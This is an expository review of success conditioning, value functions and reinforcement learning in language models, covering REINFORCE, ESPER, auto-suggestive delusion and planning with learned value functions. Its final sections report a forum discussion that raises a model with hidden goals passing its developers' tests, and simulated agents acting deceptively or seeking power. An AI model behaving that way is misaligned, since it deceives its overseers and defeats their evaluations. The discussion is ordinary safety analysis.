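REINFORCE, one of the oldest reinforcement learning methods, samples answers from the current model and makes the rewarded ones more probable. Russo proves that this is success conditioning, or training a model on its own successes, done in very small steps with fresh samples after each. At the start of each step, the direction that best imitates successful answers is also the direction that increases the success rate fastest.

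Russo also worked out how much a single choice gains from conditioning when later steps stay as they were:

relative improvement = (standard deviation of the actions' success rates / their average)²

In the game, the success rates are 10% and 30%, with an average of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The relative improvement is (10/20)², or 25%, which raises the winning rate from 20% to the 25% found above. The gain is much smaller when the success rates are close. If one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, conditioning raises the overall rate from 50% to only 50.005%, although always choosing the second would give 50.5%. Most individual tokens probably make as little difference to whether a long answer succeeds, so a single round of conditioning would hardly change their probabilities.

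Laidlaw and colleagues found that deep reinforcement learning tends to succeed in environments where the best action is the same whether later play is random or perfect. Karwowski and Douglas connect this finding with incoherence.

To test the connection, the researchers generated 140 small artificial environments with between 4 and 122 situations each. The incoherence of a goal-conditioned random player had a correlation of 0.40 with how often the two kinds of best action differed, and 0.24 with an estimate of how far ahead a learner needs to look. Both correlations are almost certainly positive, but the stronger one accounts for only about 16% of the variation. Over four rounds of retraining, average reward rose as incoherence fell, with a correlation of 0.98 within a typical environment. The researchers suggest using incoherence to monitor training, though they haven't tested this on a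 trained sequence model. They propose chess as a next step because an experimenter can control the training games and calculate the answers to both questions.

They cite Coconut's answer probabilities as empirical evidence for their view that conditioning works through values. This evidence is weak because the probabilities are a policy copied from correct solutions. The theorems don't depend on this evidence.

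### Mistaking luck for skill

Conditioning on an outcome also selects the cases in which people were lucky. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a gambling task that has three actions, all equally common in the data. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Among the records that end with a payment of 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used the gamble. A model conditioned on receiving 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages

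2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

More data would not change this, because conditioning leaves out every record in which the same gamble lost.

This is consistent with the proof that conditioning never lowers the chance of success, since the model receives a reward of 1 in 83% of its attempts, compared with 50% in the data. But the proof covers only the outcome the model is conditioned on, and receiving 1 doesn't depend on how large the losses are in other attempts. Russo examined the same problem with 100 actions, of which 99 gave volatile rewards averaging 0.5 and one reliably gave about 0.9. Conditioning on a fairly high reward picked out the reliable action better than conditioning on the faithful measure of success. Conditioning on an extremely high reward favoured the volatile actions, which occasionally reached it, and the average reward fell below that of the original policy.

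Paster and colleagues proved that a model can reliably achieve a goal by conditioning on it only if knowing the goal was reached gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the model's actions. Their method, ESPER, therefore groups records of past play by what the player did rather than by chance events. It labels each record with its group's average reward and conditions the model on that average.

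| Task | Conditioned on actual reward | Conditioned on group average (ESPER) |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an opponent whose moves involve chance | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

A conversation has the same structure, since the model doesn't control the other person's replies. If the training data includes a clumsy sales pitch to a customer who had already decided to buy, a model conditioned on sales will learn the pitch as an example of how to make a sale.

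Douglas and colleagues describe a related failure, which earlier work called auto-suggestive delusion. It arises when the model lacks information that the original writer had. Suppose a model has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In its training text, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model treats its own guess as evidence and continues as though Maxwell were the author. This describes more precisely what Bubeck observed when GPT-4's mistakes became part of its "truth".

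In one experiment, a model learned to open a padlock by watching experts set 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings were always the same. The other five changed every time, and only the experts knew what they were. The model learned to assume that any switch already flipped was set correctly, which was true of the experts' choices but not of its own guesses. Training on its own attempts reduced a measure of this false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still didn't know the five changing settings.

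### Using a separate value function as a guide

A developer can train a second network to supply useful values instead of relying on the language model to have them. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) did this in *Planning without Search* for agents built on GPT-4, whose weights they could not change.

The value function is a small network that estimates how likely a strategy is to lead to a particular later outcome, given a summary of the situation. It was trained on several thousand recorded attempts by weaker agents. When GPT-4 proposes a strategy, a language model generates two good and two bad outcomes, and the value function estimates the probability of each. GPT-4 then receives the outcomes with their probabilities and may revise its strategy once.

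In one example, the agent was asking a sceptical person to donate to a charity and planned to describe the charity's achievements. The value function gave a 58% chance that the person would remain unconvinced. The agent then decided to offer financial reports and third-party endorsements instead.

The table shows averages over 100 runs. In Avalon, a game of hidden roles, the agent played the hardest role. Another language model simulated the donors, who could give up to $2. The search methods differed by task and simulated 30 possible continuations before each decision.

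| Method | Online shopping: success | Avalon: wins | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 27% | 21% | $0.54 |
| Best search method | 48% | 42% | $0.78 |
| GPT-4 with the value function | 48% | 47% | $0.87 |
| Value function with a single score | 27% | 25% | $0.53 |

The gains over plain written reasoning are large. The new method's lead over search in Avalon could be chance, since there were only 100 runs, but the method took 6 seconds per decision, compared with 62 for search. When the value function gave only an overall chance of success, without describing outcomes, the benefit almost disappeared. GPT-4 evidently could not improve a strategy without a description of what might go wrong.

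This does not prove that GPT-4 had no values of its own, because the value function may have helped by supplying information about how these shops, players and donors behave. It had been trained on thousands of attempts at each task, and GPT-4 had not. Hong and colleagues had to train a new value function for each task.

Their training method also addresses incoherence. It penalises estimates that are too low more heavily than estimates that are too high, which moves the value of a situation towards what the better follow-ups in the data achieve. In the game above, ordinary conditioning gives A a value of 0.1 because it averages over everyone's follow-ups. A value function based only on the best follow-up would give A a value of 1.

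Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, encoded value estimates in the hidden states of a reward model, a language model that scores another model's answers. During training, they made the hidden state at one point in a good answer more similar to a later state in the same answer and less similar to states from a bad answer. The similarity between a partial answer's hidden state and the average state at the end of good answers then estimates how promising the partial answer is.

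With this training, the reward model became up to 9 percentage points more likely to score a random correct mathematical solution above a random incorrect one. By abandoning unpromising solutions early, the researchers could discard up to 55% of the generated tokens and keep similar or better accuracy. They also used the estimates to steer a Llama 3 model, which raised the helpfulness of its answers by 9.6% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Adding a signal about later text to the hidden states thus made them more useful as values, even in a model that had already been pre-trained and instruction-tuned.

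Value functions are also hard to train for long tasks, because it is difficult to learn how much one movement contributes to a distant result. *SeeQ* (2026) therefore trains one to estimate a robot's progress on the current subtask instead of the whole task. The value function scores several candidate movements, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. A robot that follows these scores needs something else to choose a sensible series of subtasks.

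### What a goal in the prompt would do

Suppose a language model has learned from people's games, and someone describes the game with moves A and B to it and tells it to win. The table shows how the model would play if it were only locally consistent, if it looked ahead based on those games, or if it planned with its own later moves in mind.

| What the model has | Opens with A | Right follow-up after A | Wins |
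|---|---|---|---|
| Local consistency only | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Look-ahead based on people's games | 25% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Planning based on its own play | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that is only locally consistent would treat the goal as more text to be consistent with. It might write in a more confident tone, but its moves would be no better suited to winning. A model that looks ahead would pursue the goal, but would avoid strategies that most people fail to complete. If asked to prove a theorem, it would tend to choose a standard method over an unusual one that needs several good steps in a row, even if it could carry out all of them.

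The second model plans in a weak sense, since the stated goal changes its choice of move, but it misjudges its own part in the rest of the game. An experimenter could test for this by varying who the prompt says will finish the game. In one version, the model makes only the first move before an ordinary person takes over, and in the other, the model plays to the end. A planner should open with B in the first version and A in the second, while a model that relies on people's games would favour B in both.

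Neither Douglas and colleagues nor Karwowski and Douglas measured incoherence in a large language model. Douglas and colleagues suggest that incoherence may partly explain why language models need carefully written prompts, but they did not test this. Trelawney showed that a model can get better at writing towards a given later sentence if its training text includes such goals, but it did not test whether the model's predictions accounted for its own later choices. Deployed models should be less incoherent than purely pre-trained ones, because reinforcement learning trains them on the results of their own answers.

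### How a language model could come to pursue goals

Before AI agents were common, people in an online forum discussed how a system that only outputs likely text could ever pursue a goal. One detailed answer listed five ways:

- The model imitates a person who has a goal.
- Someone asks it which actions would have led to a given outcome.
- It learns to reason towards goals internally because that improves its predictions, and then does so in other situations.
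- Developers train it by reinforcement learning.
- A separate program uses it to predict the results of many possible actions and carries out the best one.

The answer's author thought imitation was the most common route at the time. The third route seemed the most speculative but also the most worrying, because a model with its own goal might predict well only to further that goal, and so pass its developers' tests. In 2026, the person who asked the question wrote that it now seemed obvious how language models could serve as agents.

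Another participant gave goal-conditioning, the second item, roughly a 45% chance of being much safer than reinforcement learning. On this view, a conditioned model learns to reproduce poor outcomes as well as good ones and acts like a successful agent only when asked to. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* similarly argues that such models return situations that meet a condition, weighted by how likely those situations were to begin with, rather than working with preferences as agents do. A critic replied that an agent simulated by a language model could be as dangerous as any other, since it could act deceptively or try to gain power to reach its goal.

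The optimistic side can make a more specific argument from incoherence. A model that predicts the later steps of a plan as if average people would carry them out will avoid plans that need many unusual steps in a row, and a dangerous plan might well need them. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately preserve this weakness to limit what a model can do. But the protection depends on how the model was trained. If developers keep only successful attempts and retrain on them, as many already do to improve their models, each round brings the model closer to the policy that reinforcement learning aims for.
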